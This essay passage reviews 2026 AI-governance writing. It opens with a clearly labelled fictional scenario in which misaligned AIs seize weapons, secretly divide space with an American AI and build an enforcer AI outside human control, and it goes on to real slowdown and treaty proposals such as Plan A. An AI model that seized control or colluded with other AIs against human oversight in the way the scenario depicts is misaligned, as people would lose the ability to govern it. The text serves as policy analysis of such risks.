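The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a deal in a fictional scenario, which shows how a bargain might work but is not evidence that one would happen. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2, two AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's, have gained control of weapons in several countries. They would probably lose a war against Elara-3, the American AI, but the war would kill many people, which Elara-3 wants to avoid.

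The three AIs therefore divide space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. The other two also leave Earth to Elara-3. Elara-3 accepts less than its strength would justify, partly because it is more averse to risk. On Forethought's assumptions, an actor would take a guaranteed quarter of everything unless its chance of winning the whole was above about 85%.

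None of the three can rely on the others to keep this promise, since Elara-3 could soon become superintelligent and the others might acquire a decisive weapon. They design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms-control treaty and, secretly, their division of space. Consensus-1 needs special chips, and making enough of them will take nearly a year. Until inspectors have better tools, the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The three also cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model on them.

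The shutdown lasts for months and badly damages the economy. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 is running on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress has replaced the ban. Household robots, fusion power and fast space travel follow.

In this story, the AIs negotiate because they can harm one another, but research stops because they agree to stop it. It resumes once they have an easier way to enforce the agreement. Even then, they are not entirely sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it, which is the problem Salib describes.

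The scenario's author thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war instead. He chose the version where it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

### A proposal for a verified slowdown

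In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, recommended a real treaty. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and says it is not a forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that AI companies should be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

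*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the two countries could cooperate without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Companies would continue to train models below a capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development when AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

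The plan is meant to hold this position only temporarily. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of the chips might develop a dangerous AI after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train such an AI on hardware small enough to conceal. The agreement might also collapse, as arms-control treaties often have. The plan puts the chance that it would dissolve or weaken significantly before 2040 at about 50%.

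Even during this slowdown, the world would change very quickly. *Introducing Plan A* forecasts that the economy will grow by tens of per cent a year and eventually by more than 100%, with a cure for cancer by 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". Uneven growth could upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese one in ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties could monitor. This is a negotiated version of the speed limit implied by Powell's model.

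Many people in the AI industry want governments to prepare something similar. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that July asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's message. Fortune (2026) explains that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The companies were therefore asking for an outside authority to impose a restraint that competition had not produced.

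Supporters of a deal disagree about its purpose. Replying to a summary of Forethought's paper by finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one reader suggested that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence and give each side's values some weight in its decisions. Another thought countries able to cooperate so closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

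Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty closer to that second view. It would limit the computation used in a training run, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The ban would cover discoveries that need little computing power, which are much harder to police than data centres. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also believe the political will for it does not yet exist.
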